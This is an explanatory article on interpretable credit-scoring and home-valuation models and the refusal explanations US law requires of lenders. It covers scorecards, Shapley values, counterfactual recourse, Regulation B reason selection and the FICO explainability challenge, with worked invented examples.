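# Interpretable models for credit approval and house valuation, and the explanations that regulators and affected people need

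## How credit and house-price models work, and who needs them explained

Lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, meaning fail to repay a loan as agreed. Mortgage lenders, tax offices and property websites use automated valuation models (AVMs) to estimate what a home would sell for. Both kinds of model turn a list of facts about a person or a building into one number. Each fact, such as the share of a credit card's limit in use or the floor area of a flat, is called a feature.

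*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) traces credit scoring to a 1941 study of instalment loans and says that logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, became the dominant method in the 1990s. Lenders have since adopted more complicated methods. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring in November 2024. Logistic regression and its relatives are still the dominant methods for estimating default risk, however.

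An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. The opposite is a black box, and a model can be one for two reasons that need different remedies. It may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it, or it may be simple but kept secret by its owner. For example, a one-page points table that a bank keeps secret is a black box to applicants, even though the bank's staff can follow it easily.

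### What the models predict

A credit model learns from past loans, for which the lender knows the borrower's features at the time of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted chances of default agree with what happened. The usual penalty, log-loss, is −ln(p) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid, where p is the predicted chance of default. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a borrower defaults, a prediction of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6, while a prediction of 50% gives only 0.7.

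Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has an 8% chance of defaulting. If the model is well calibrated, about eight in a hundred applicants with that estimate will default, but the estimate doesn't show which eight. The lender sets a threshold and refuses applicants above it or charges them more. That threshold is a business decision, and another lender could accept an applicant at 8%. When a lender refuses an applicant, it gets no evidence on whether the refusal was a mistake, because the applicant has no loan to repay.

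A valuation model learns from past sales. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a model is fitted to a table of properties and their prices by minimising the prediction error, often the average squared error. The features cover the property's structure (size, number of rooms) and its location (coordinates, distance to amenities). A simpler method, nearest-neighbour prediction, takes the three or ten most similar or closest properties and interpolates between their prices. This resembles how human valuers take recent sales of similar properties, called comparable sales, and adjust for differences.

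The effect of an estimated price depends on how it is used. If a bank lends up to 80% of a home's value, lowering the valuation from 260,000 to 240,000 reduces the maximum loan from 208,000 to 192,000. The buyer must then find the missing 16,000 or lose the purchase. A homeowner whose tax depends on the valuation is instead harmed by a figure that is too high, because they pay more tax every year. Valuation errors are easier to detect than errors in lending decisions because many homes eventually sell.

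### Three audiences and their questions

The affected person wants to know whether the data are right, whether there are grounds to object, and what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list similar aims: to understand why the decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result in future. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic. This argument is convincing for a person who wants to know what to change, but less so for one who wants to object. An applicant can dispute a debt that belongs to someone else without seeing the model, but has to see the points table to argue that it penalizes a short credit history too heavily.

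The auditor or validator, who may work for the lender or an outside firm, asks whether the model is sound and lawful across thousands of cases. In the United States, the official commentary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, calls for lenders to revalidate a credit scoring system often enough to keep it statistically sound. They might check the delinquency rate in each score interval, or compare recent applicants with the population on which they validated the system. Under the same commentary, a scoring system may not use any protected trait except age as a variable, and an elderly applicant's age may not count against them. The BIS, which serves central banks, says poor explainability increases model risk because it makes it hard to assess whether a model is appropriate.

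Regulators and courts need to know whether someone met a legal duty, for example whether a lender sent the required notice and gave its real reasons. A judge can often decide this without understanding the whole model, but needs evidence that connects the stated reasons to the calculation. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and link it to accountability, compliance and consumer trust.

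One explanation will rarely serve all of these people. An applicant who is told "Your card balances are too high" has something to work on, but a validator needs to know whether high balances still predict default among this year's applicants, and a court needs to know whether the lender treated other applicants the same way.

### A scorecard worked by hand

The oldest kind of credit model still in wide use is the scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. The example below is invented. Card utilisation is the share of the card limit in use, and a recent enquiry is a lender's check of the applicant's credit file after they apply for credit. The pass mark is 140.

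| Feature | Best band | Middle band | Lowest band | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Card utilisation | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 45 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 195 | 125 | 50 | 90 |

The applicant has a middling payment record, cards close to their limit, a short credit history and a moderate number of enquiries. The points add up to 35 + 10 + 15 + 30 = 90, which is 50 short, so the lender refuses. Anyone with the table can redo this sum in a few seconds and check each band against the credit file. The table also shows part of the lender's policy, since a person in the middle band on everything scores 125 and fails. It does not determine which shortfalls the lender should name in a refusal letter, because there is more than one defensible way to rank them.

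The modeller calculates the points from data, commonly by the method that Kanziga and colleagues follow. The modeller sorts each feature's values into bands and computes a "weight of evidence" for each band by dividing the share of all repaying borrowers who fall in the band by the share of all defaulters who do, then taking the natural logarithm. A band with 30% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, and a band with equal shares has a weight of zero. Logistic regression then finds a multiplier for each feature, and the lender can rescale the results and round them to whole points.

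### The additive form

The scorecard belongs to a larger family, the additive models, in which

score = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn).

Here x1 to xn are the features and each f is a rule that turns one feature into one contribution. In the scorecard the constant is zero and each f is a row of the table. High utilisation earns 10 points whatever the other three rows contain, and this separateness makes the model easy to read.

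Logistic regression has the same form on a particular scale. If p is the chance of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model sets

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βnxn.

Each contribution is a coefficient times a feature, and a higher total now means more risk. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies every applicant's odds of default by e to the power of its coefficient, but the change in probability varies. A contribution of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 12% chance of default to 21% and a 50% chance to 67%. A statement such as "this feature added nine percentage points to your risk" is therefore true only for a particular starting probability.

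*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced a newer member of the family, the explainable boosting machine, as part of a Microsoft software package. Training fits a very small decision tree to one feature, corrects the prediction slightly, then moves to the next feature, cycling through them for thousands of rounds if necessary. Adding up all the small trees for a feature produces one curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. The curve can follow changes in the data, so risk might stay flat up to 30% utilisation and climb steeply after 80%. To predict, the program looks up one value per feature and adds them, as a clerk would with a scorecard. An optional step adds terms of the form f(xi, xj) for selected pairs of features. These terms often improve accuracy and a chart can still display them, but each one's contribution belongs to two features jointly, so the model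 no longer has the simple form above.

House prices fit the pattern too. Take the formula

price = 60,000 + 3,000 × square metres − 1,000 × minutes to the station.

The predicted price of a 70-square-metre flat ten minutes from the station is 60,000 + 210,000 − 10,000 = 260,000. Each coefficient describes the price difference between flats that differ by one unit in one feature and are alike in the other. Larger flats may also have better kitchens or be on quieter streets, and part of the 3,000 per square metre may reflect those advantages, so a ten-square-metre extension would not necessarily add 30,000 to the price of this flat.

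### Models that do not separate by feature

Boosted trees do well in credit scoring, and Geerts and colleagues treat them as the state of the art for house prices. These models are also sums, but the terms they add are trees. One tree might split applicants by utilisation, then split the heavy users by recent enquiries and the light users by payment record. The effect of an enquiry then depends on the applicant's utilisation. With several hundred such trees, the model contains no single figure for the contribution of enquiries. A neural network mixes the features even earlier. It forms many weighted sums of all the inputs, applies a non-linear function to each, and feeds the results into further layers of the same kind. Whether lenders and valuers gain enough accuracy from these models to justify the loss of interpretability is disputed.

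Software for boosted trees reports which features matter most, for instance by counting how often a feature appears in a split or measuring how much it improves the fit. Schwartz and colleagues point out that these figures leave out the direction of the effect. An applicant would learn that utilisation is important to the model, but not whether theirs helped or hurt.

Some designs combine both kinds of model. Kanziga and colleagues tested a logistic scorecard with a boosted-tree correction on survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and measured how much of each person's prediction came from the readable part. Predictions were mostly unreadable 18 percentage points more often for rural respondents than for urban ones, and 32 points more often for people with at most primary schooling than for those with more. The data recorded who had a bank account, as a stand-in for creditworthiness.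 The measure also tends to rate high predictions as more readable, so part of the gap may come from how it is calculated. Still, a lender using such a model could end up with good explanations for its better-off customers and poor ones for the rest.

When nobody can read a model, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the one being explained. The explanation may be wrong about the model, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does. A scorecard avoids this problem because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, a simple model is its own best explanation.

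### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, is now among the most common in credit research. It uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players, to divide the difference between one prediction and a baseline among the model's features. SHAP switches the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

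To show the arithmetic with two features, suppose a boosted-tree model values the same flat at 260,000, and the baseline is a flat of 50 square metres twenty minutes from the station.

| Floor area | Minutes to station | Model's price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 190,000 |
| 70 | 20 | 230,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 70 | 10 | 260,000 |

If floor area changes first, it adds 40,000 and the station then adds 30,000. If the station changes first, it adds 10,000 and floor area then adds 60,000. The averages, 50,000 for floor area and 20,000 for the station, add up to the 70,000 gap. The linear formula gives the same prices for the baseline flat and the actual one, but its Shapley values are 60,000 for floor area and 10,000 for the station. Each feature adds the same amount in either order, because that amount is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline. Ten features can be ordered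 in over 3.6 million ways, so practical programs use sampling, or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. This proof gives the method much of its authority, but it assumes a baseline and a meaning of "missing", and both are open to choice. If the flat is compared with one of 90 square metres, also ten minutes from the station, the linear formula gives floor area a share of minus 60,000 instead of plus 60,000. A program can replace a missing feature with values taken at random from other properties, which may create a tiny flat with five bedrooms, or only with values that are plausible given the other features. The two procedures are guaranteed to agree only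 if the features are statistically independent, and they seldom are in housing and credit.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this kind relies on assumptions and that users should report the ones they made. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An applicant could therefore receive different main factors depending on which software the lender uses.

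### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues hold all other variables constant and prefer the smallest change that works, but they recommend giving several alternatives because the smallest change may not be the most useful.

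For the applicant with 90 points, no change in a single row is enough. Moving to the best band for utilisation adds 40 points, for a total of 130. Moving to the best band for both utilisation and enquiries brings the total to exactly 140. The middle band for utilisation and the best band for age of oldest account also give 140, but the applicant would have to wait for the account to age.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to reverse a decision by changing features they can actually change. Its program searches the permitted changes and either returns the easiest one that works or proves that none exists. A transparent model does not guarantee recourse. For example, someone in the lowest band for both payment record and age of account can see from the scorecard that they can reach at most 10 + 50 + 15 + 40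 = 115, however carefully they manage the other two rows. The paper also distinguishes recourse from the reasons for a refusal, because the easiest feature to change may not be the one that weighed most in the decision.

### Proxies and disparate impact

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait such as race or sex. A postcode can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The age of a person's oldest account, which the scorecard uses, may also be a proxy, since it tends to be lower for young people and recent immigrants. The points table shows how many points an applicant loses because of this feature, but finding out whom it affects requires data on the applicants.

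Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. One common measure divides one group's approval rate by another's, so rates of 45% and 60% give a ratio of 0.75. This ratio shows only that the approval rates differ. The legal argument is usually about the justification, which requires the lender to show what a model feature contributes to a legitimate purpose such as predicting default.

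In 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims in lending, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It argued that the Act's text refers to discrimination, not effects. The revised commentary still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies if they are intentionally designed or applied to favour or disadvantage a protected group. Intent is therefore the central issue, and it is difficult to infer from any model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave 21 July 2026 as the effective date and thought it unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes,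 as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them together with the Legal Defense Fund. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, and states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

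## The US refusal letter: how the principal reasons for denying credit are chosen

A US lender that turns down the applicant with 90 points must tell them why, or tell them that they may ask for the reasons. This duty comes from a 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and from Regulation B. It covers every "adverse action", which includes refusing credit, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice.

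### What the lender has to state

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must be in writing and include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a paragraph on the ban on discrimination, and the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also contain either the specific reasons or an offer to supply them if the applicant asks within 60 days. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally.

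The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "you scored 90 and needed 140" would break the rule even if it were true. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds three conditions for lenders that use a scoring system. They must give only reasons related to factors the system scored, include every factor that was a principal reason, and name the real factor even when the applicant will see no connection with repaying a loan, such as "age of automobile". The rule doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

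Many lenders combine a score with other checks. In that case, the reasons in the letter must come from the stage the applicant failed. If someone passes the score and a loan officer refuses them after reading the file, the letter must give the officer's reasons. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses, the letter must give reasons from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

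One comment considerably limits what the lender must explain, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people will guess correctly that their residence was too short, but they may guess wrong about "age of automobile", since a lender could plausibly dislike an old car (poor collateral) or a new one (another loan to pay off).

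According to the court rulings and the Senate report that the CFPB has cited, Congress wanted lenders to explain refusals so that they would be less inclined to discriminate, and so that applicants could improve their credit or correct a mistake. A list of factor names helps fairly well with correcting mistakes, because an applicant who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong. It is less helpful for improving credit, for reasons that the scorecard will show.

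### The second list of reasons

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the lender relied on a report from a credit bureau or another consumer reporting agency. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and identify the agency. The lender must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. Finally, it must tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

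The score comes with the "key factors" that lowered it, usually at most four, in order of importance. These factors explain the bureau's score, but the lender may have refused credit for other reasons, such as income or the size of the deposit. Disclosing the key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA. A refused applicant can receive one letter with two different lists of reasons, both correct, because one explains the score and the other explains the lender's decision.

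The applicant's rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a lender that refuses a borrower after looking at their rental history. If the lender bought the record from a consumer reporting agency, the borrower can see the file and dispute it. If the record came from another outside source, such as the landlord, under the statute the borrower can only ask, in writing and within 60 days, for the nature of the information. The lender must give the reasons ECOA requires in both cases, but the borrower will find it hard to contest "rental history" without seeing which month the landlord marked as late.

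Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### The circulars on complex models, and their withdrawal

Regulation B's comments describe scoring systems in which each factor has its own score. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars, a form of guidance to enforcement agencies, on how the duty to give the principal reasons for a denial applies to lenders with more complicated models.

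*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) says that a lender must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm is. ECOA does not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if it can't give accurate reasons, and the lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence, according to the circular. Post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a footnote requires the lender to be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

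CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that it is not enough for lenders to tick the closest reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample letters, as they had been tempted to do. If a lender uses a model and refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a card limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB also argued that naming the factor precisely matters more because lenders need not explain how it affected the decision.

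On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave three grounds: it now wants to issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance, it is cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. The notice called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not criticise either circular's reasoning. NCLC (2025), the consumer-law centre, tells lawyers that they can still use the circulars' arguments in court, and notes that the statutes, regulations and official comments are unchanged. NCLC writes for lawyers who sue lenders, but the legal texts support it on this point. The 2026 amendments also appear to have left the notice rules unchanged, based on the law firm summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation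 B*, which lists disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

Most of what the CFPB wrote in the circulars was already binding and still is. For instance, the comments on the sample forms forbid lenders from simply checking the closest reason listed. The main loss is the footnote on validating post-hoc explanations, because Regulation B has no equivalent sentence. A court could still reach the same result from the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the factors scored, since a lender that has never checked its explanation tool can't know whether its reasons are accurate. The CFPB itself is now plainly less likely to bring such a case.

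### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

The lender has to decide which of the applicant's four scores were the principal reasons for the denial. It cannot decide from a low number alone, because the rows have different scales, and a score of 15 out of 45 may be common or unusual.

The official comments describe two ways to make the rows comparable. The lender can measure how far each score falls below the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows.

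| Feature | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | 10 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 28 |
| Age of oldest account | 15 | 38 | 23 | 27 | 12 |
| Recent enquiries | 30 | 32 | 2 | 31 | 1 |
| Total | 90 | 142 | 52 | 141 | 51 |

The applicant's main problems are the age of their oldest account and their payment record when they are compared with people who barely passed, but card utilisation and the age of their oldest account when they are compared with everyone. The applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same in both cases, and the total shortfalls differ by only one point. In this invented population, people who barely pass tend to have high card utilisation offset by a long credit history, so high utilisation barely distinguishes the refused applicant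 from them.

The comments allow either comparison, and any other method that produces results substantially similar to one of them. For example, a lender might subtract each score from the most points available in its row. The differences are 25, 40, 30 and 10, so utilisation ranks first and account age second, as in the comparison with all applicants.

The number of reasons matters too. A lender that lists three would name payment record, utilisation and account age under either comparison, and only the order would differ. The choice of comparison group changes which reasons appear when the list is short relative to the number of features. The problem is larger for a lender whose model has thirty features than for one using a four-row card, because a letter with room for four reasons leaves out 26 of the thirty features.

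Comparing an applicant with people who barely passed shows what an acceptable application looks like, which suits a reader who wants to know what kept them from getting the loan. Comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants shows what is unusual about this person, and that average doesn't shift when the lender moves its pass mark. But the notice doesn't have to state the comparison group, so the reader of a letter that begins with "age of oldest account" can't tell which group the lender used.

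### Why the reasons are not a plan

An applicant given the list from the all-applicant comparison will probably start with card utilisation, since they can't make an account age faster. But reaching the best band for utilisation still leaves them ten points short of 140, so they also need to reach the best band for recent enquiries.

Enquiries came last under both comparisons, with shortfalls of two points and one, so a lender that gives two or three reasons would never mention them. If the applicant then applied to several other lenders, each of which checked their file, they could drop to the lowest band for enquiries. After paying off their cards, they would then have 35 + 50 + 15 + 15 = 115 points.

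The list drawn from people who barely passed is even less useful as advice. It begins with account age and payment record. Reaching the best band on both would add 55 points, enough to pass, but would take years.

The letters can still be correct, because a principal reason is something that set this application apart from others, and enquiries hardly did. Recourse depends on how many points are still available in each row and how hard they are to get. Regulation B requires lenders to give only the reasons, although Congress hoped that these would help people improve their credit.

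### Reasons from boosted trees

A boosted-tree model has no rows to compare, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Lenders can instead use Shapley values, with an applicant who passed as the baseline.

The lender computes each feature's share of the gap for several passing applicants and averages the shares. The feature with the largest average becomes the leading reason. On a scorecard, where each row adds the same points regardless of order, this procedure gives exactly the shortfalls in the table above. It is therefore a natural extension of the comparison with people who barely passed, although the official comments do not mention it. The lender still has to decide whom to compare with.

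Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much that choice matters. They simulated loan applicants, using their own formula for each person's true chance of default so they could check estimates against the right answer. Each record had six groups of features: revolving credit (card limits, balances and utilisation), delinquency (missed payments), file age, credit seeking (enquiries and new accounts), instalment debt and public records. They generated five sets of 300,000 records, trained boosted trees on part of each set, and refused the riskiest 20%. For 400 refused applicants in each set, they computed Shapley values against 50 applicants who had narrowly passed.

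The refused applicants' log-odds of default (the natural logarithm of the odds) were on average 1.48 higher than their comparison group's, so their odds of default were about 4.4 times as high. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of them and revolving credit for 26%. Sudjianto and Burakov then changed only the comparison group, keeping the same model and refused applicants. They used the 50 applicants most similar to the refused applicant, as measured by the model's trees, instead of 50 drawn at random from everyone who had narrowly passed. This changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants.

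By contrast, replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only about 7%. Training with a different boosted-tree program changed it for 3% to 6%. In this experiment, a choice that lenders may treat as a technical setting affected the letters several times as much as model errors did. However, the model was very good and was trained on data with no gaps. A poorer model would narrow the difference.

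For example, one refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a card limit of about $30,800. The figures are contributions to the gap in log-odds.

| Feature group | Compared with a random sample of those who just passed | Compared with the most similar of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| File age | +0.40 | 0.00 |
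| Credit seeking | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The random sample also used 53% of its card limits on average, but only about half of it had any account 30 or more days overdue, so missed payments explain the whole difference. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so card use becomes the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because it had the largest change they could find among applicants whose leading reason moved in this direction, and typical changes are smaller.

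The file-age row is also odd because this applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but the length of their credit history counted against them in the comparison with the random sample. In the formula that Sudjianto and Burakov wrote, a short history lowers the risk of people who use a large share of their card limit. They built in this reversal on purpose and do not suggest that real lending works that way. But boosted trees can learn such patterns, and a lender that found one would have to list file age as this applicant's second reason. The lender need not say how the factor counted, so the applicant would read "length of credit history" and almost certainly conclude that their history was too short.

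The paper's title refers to a different measurement, which starts from the weight of evidence behind a scorecard's points. The ordinary version gives everyone in a band the same value. The conditional version asks what a feature adds once the lender knows the rest of this person's file:

conditional weight = ln(odds of default given the full record) − ln(odds given the record without this feature group).

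Suppose people whose records match an applicant's in everything but card data default 10% of the time, and the applicant's card data raise the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25, so the card data contribute ln 2.25, or 0.81. Positive values mean higher risk here, the opposite of the scorecard convention used earlier. The odds without the feature group are an average over the card histories of similar people, so the method doesn't require treating anyone as having no cards. To estimate these odds, Sudjianto and Burakov trained a further model to predict the full model's probabilities from the remaining features. Its typical errors were 0.09 to 0.18 units, depending on the feature group, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for a separate model trained on actual defaults.

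For the applicant in the table, the true conditional weights were 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit. Both indicated a higher risk of default, whichever group the lender compared this person with. Sudjianto and Burakov say that these weights are not adverse action reasons, even though using them would avoid the choice of a comparison group. The weights describe what a feature reveals about default, whereas the letter must explain a score. In a related test, Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from the risk formula, and its conditional weight fell to zero, as it should. But its average weight over all the orders in which a lender might learn the facts, calculated in the manner of Shapley values, fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 for refused applicants, because people under financial stress tend to have more instalment debt outstanding. A letter based on that average could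 list a factor that the score did not use, which the official comments forbid.

The researchers also tried the method on 9,443 real home-equity credit records published by the scoring company FICO, using a pass mark they set themselves. The method ranked delinquency first for 39% of refused applicants, revolving credit for 32% and file age for 20%. There is no right answer to check these rankings against, and the data include no letters from lenders.

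After grouping the features, the lender still has to decide which reason to state. Limit, balance and utilisation have to move together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. A large share for "revolving credit" therefore doesn't determine whether the letter should say that the balance was too high or the limit too low, and the applicant would need to respond differently to each. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal for selecting reasons with Shapley values of this type, and concludes that the legal setting justifies some of the proposal's choices and leaves others open.

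### Counterfactuals and recourse as alternatives

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell would replace the list of factors with a statement of what would have changed the result. This supplies two things that Regulation B does not require, the direction and the size of the change. To find one, they search for an alternative applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ is the result the person wanted and d is the distance from their actual record x. Raising λ forces the search to get closer to the wanted result. For d they suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, so that a change of £1,000 in income and one of a year in age become comparable. The search needs only the model's outputs and their rates of change, so the lender can keep the model secret.

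The main difficulty is that "smallest change" has no single meaning. Suppose distance on the scorecard is the number of bands the applicant moves up. Moving up two bands is never enough, but eight different combinations of three bands reach the pass mark. One pairs utilisation with enquiries, another pairs payment record with account age, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several alternatives, which works if the lender chooses a varied set. But a list of eight is hard to use, and a lender that shortens it must again choose which changes to include.

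Ustun, Spangher and Liu narrow the choice to changes that this person can make. Their program finds the easiest action a for which the model approves x + a, where a must belong to a set of permitted actions. That set can exclude actions that reduce a person's age or the age of an account, or that result in a fractional number of cards. They measure difficulty by how far the person would have to move relative to the rest of the population, because they consider it easier to go from the middle to slightly above it than from the 90th percentile to the 95th. If the applicant can't change their past payments or the age of their account within the next few months, the program would find the only one of the eight combinations that is still possible, which is utilisation and enquiries.

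The program may instead prove that no permitted change would get the applicant approved. An applicant or auditor could not learn this from any list of principal reasons.

The method requires someone to specify which changes an applicant can make and how difficult each change would be, but the lender knows little about the applicant's life. A person with savings can clear a card balance in an afternoon, while another may need three years. The advice also holds only for the present model, which the lender may have refitted by the time the applicant comes back. The method's defenders can answer that assumptions written into a program are open to inspection, unlike those behind an ordinary letter, and that a lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. Regulation B does not require such a promise, so applicants would depend on the lender to make and keep it.

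### The hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the traditional letter and the counterfactual share a weakness. Both include only a few features, and both are useful only if several unstated assumptions hold.

A feature has to correspond to something a person can do. "Lower your utilisation" sounds like an instruction to repay debt, but a higher card limit also lowers the ratio, and asking for one may cause an enquiry that loses the applicant points elsewhere. The features also have to be comparable. The distance measure of Wachter and colleagues and the percentiles of Ustun and colleagues both use the spread of the data to compare them, but how many people have a given balance reveals little about how hard it would be for this applicant to reach it. Changing a feature can also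 affect the rest of the person's life. Someone who empties their savings to pay off a card may get the loan but be unable to cover the next car repair.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. It must stay the same long enough for the advice to work. It must also be monotonic, meaning that increasing a favourable input never hurts an application. Otherwise, an applicant who hears that £45,000 would have been enough could be refused at £50,000. Finally, the outcome must be a plain yes or no. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so a change that is just enough for approval may lead to an expensive loan.

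Barocas and colleagues also argue that having many defensible selections gives the lender power, because it can choose the one that suits it, such as the reasons least likely to provoke a complaint. To make the selection more helpful, the lender would need to know much more about the applicant's circumstances, so an explanation meant to respect people's independence would intrude more on their lives. More detailed explanations also reveal more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

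The argument is mainly about the lender's unsupervised freedom to choose what to omit, so the usual objection that every short explanation leaves something out only partly answers it. Few applicants want thirty contributions and a description of the reference group, and the CFPB's advice to stop at four reasons reflects this. A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom without making the letter much longer, by fixing one comparison group for all lenders or by requiring each lender to state which one it used. For the applicant with 90 points, adding "compared with applicants who just qualified" would be enough. The clause would not tell them how to reach 140, but it would let them understand why another lender with a similar scorecard had sent them a different list.

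## The FICO challenge: whether a credit model must be opaque to be accurate

Lenders accept the extra work of explaining boosted trees because they expect complex models to predict default better than a scorecard does. A 2018 competition produced well-known evidence against that expectation, although its organisers mainly wanted to compare explanations.

### The competition and its data

The credit-scoring company FICO announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge on 7 December 2017. Its partners were Google, Oxford, Imperial College London, MIT and the Berkeley and Irvine campuses of the University of California, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. In a press release, FICO (2018) also listed the US Department of Defense as a host and said it was holding the contest because algorithms without explanations can't meet regulatory requirements or customers'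 expectations.

Entrants received about 10,000 anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets the owner borrow against the home up to a limit. The amounts ranged from $5,000 to $150,000. Each record had 23 features from the person's credit file, such as the number of months since the oldest account opened and the percentage of accounts never paid late. Entrants had to predict whether the person fell at least 90 days behind at any time in the first 24 months. In OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023) version, the two outcomes split 52% to 48%, so a model that always guessed the more common one would be right 52% of the time. Defaults are much rarer in an ordinary loan portfolio, but FICO had selected people who were already at risk, using a rule it did not supply with the data.

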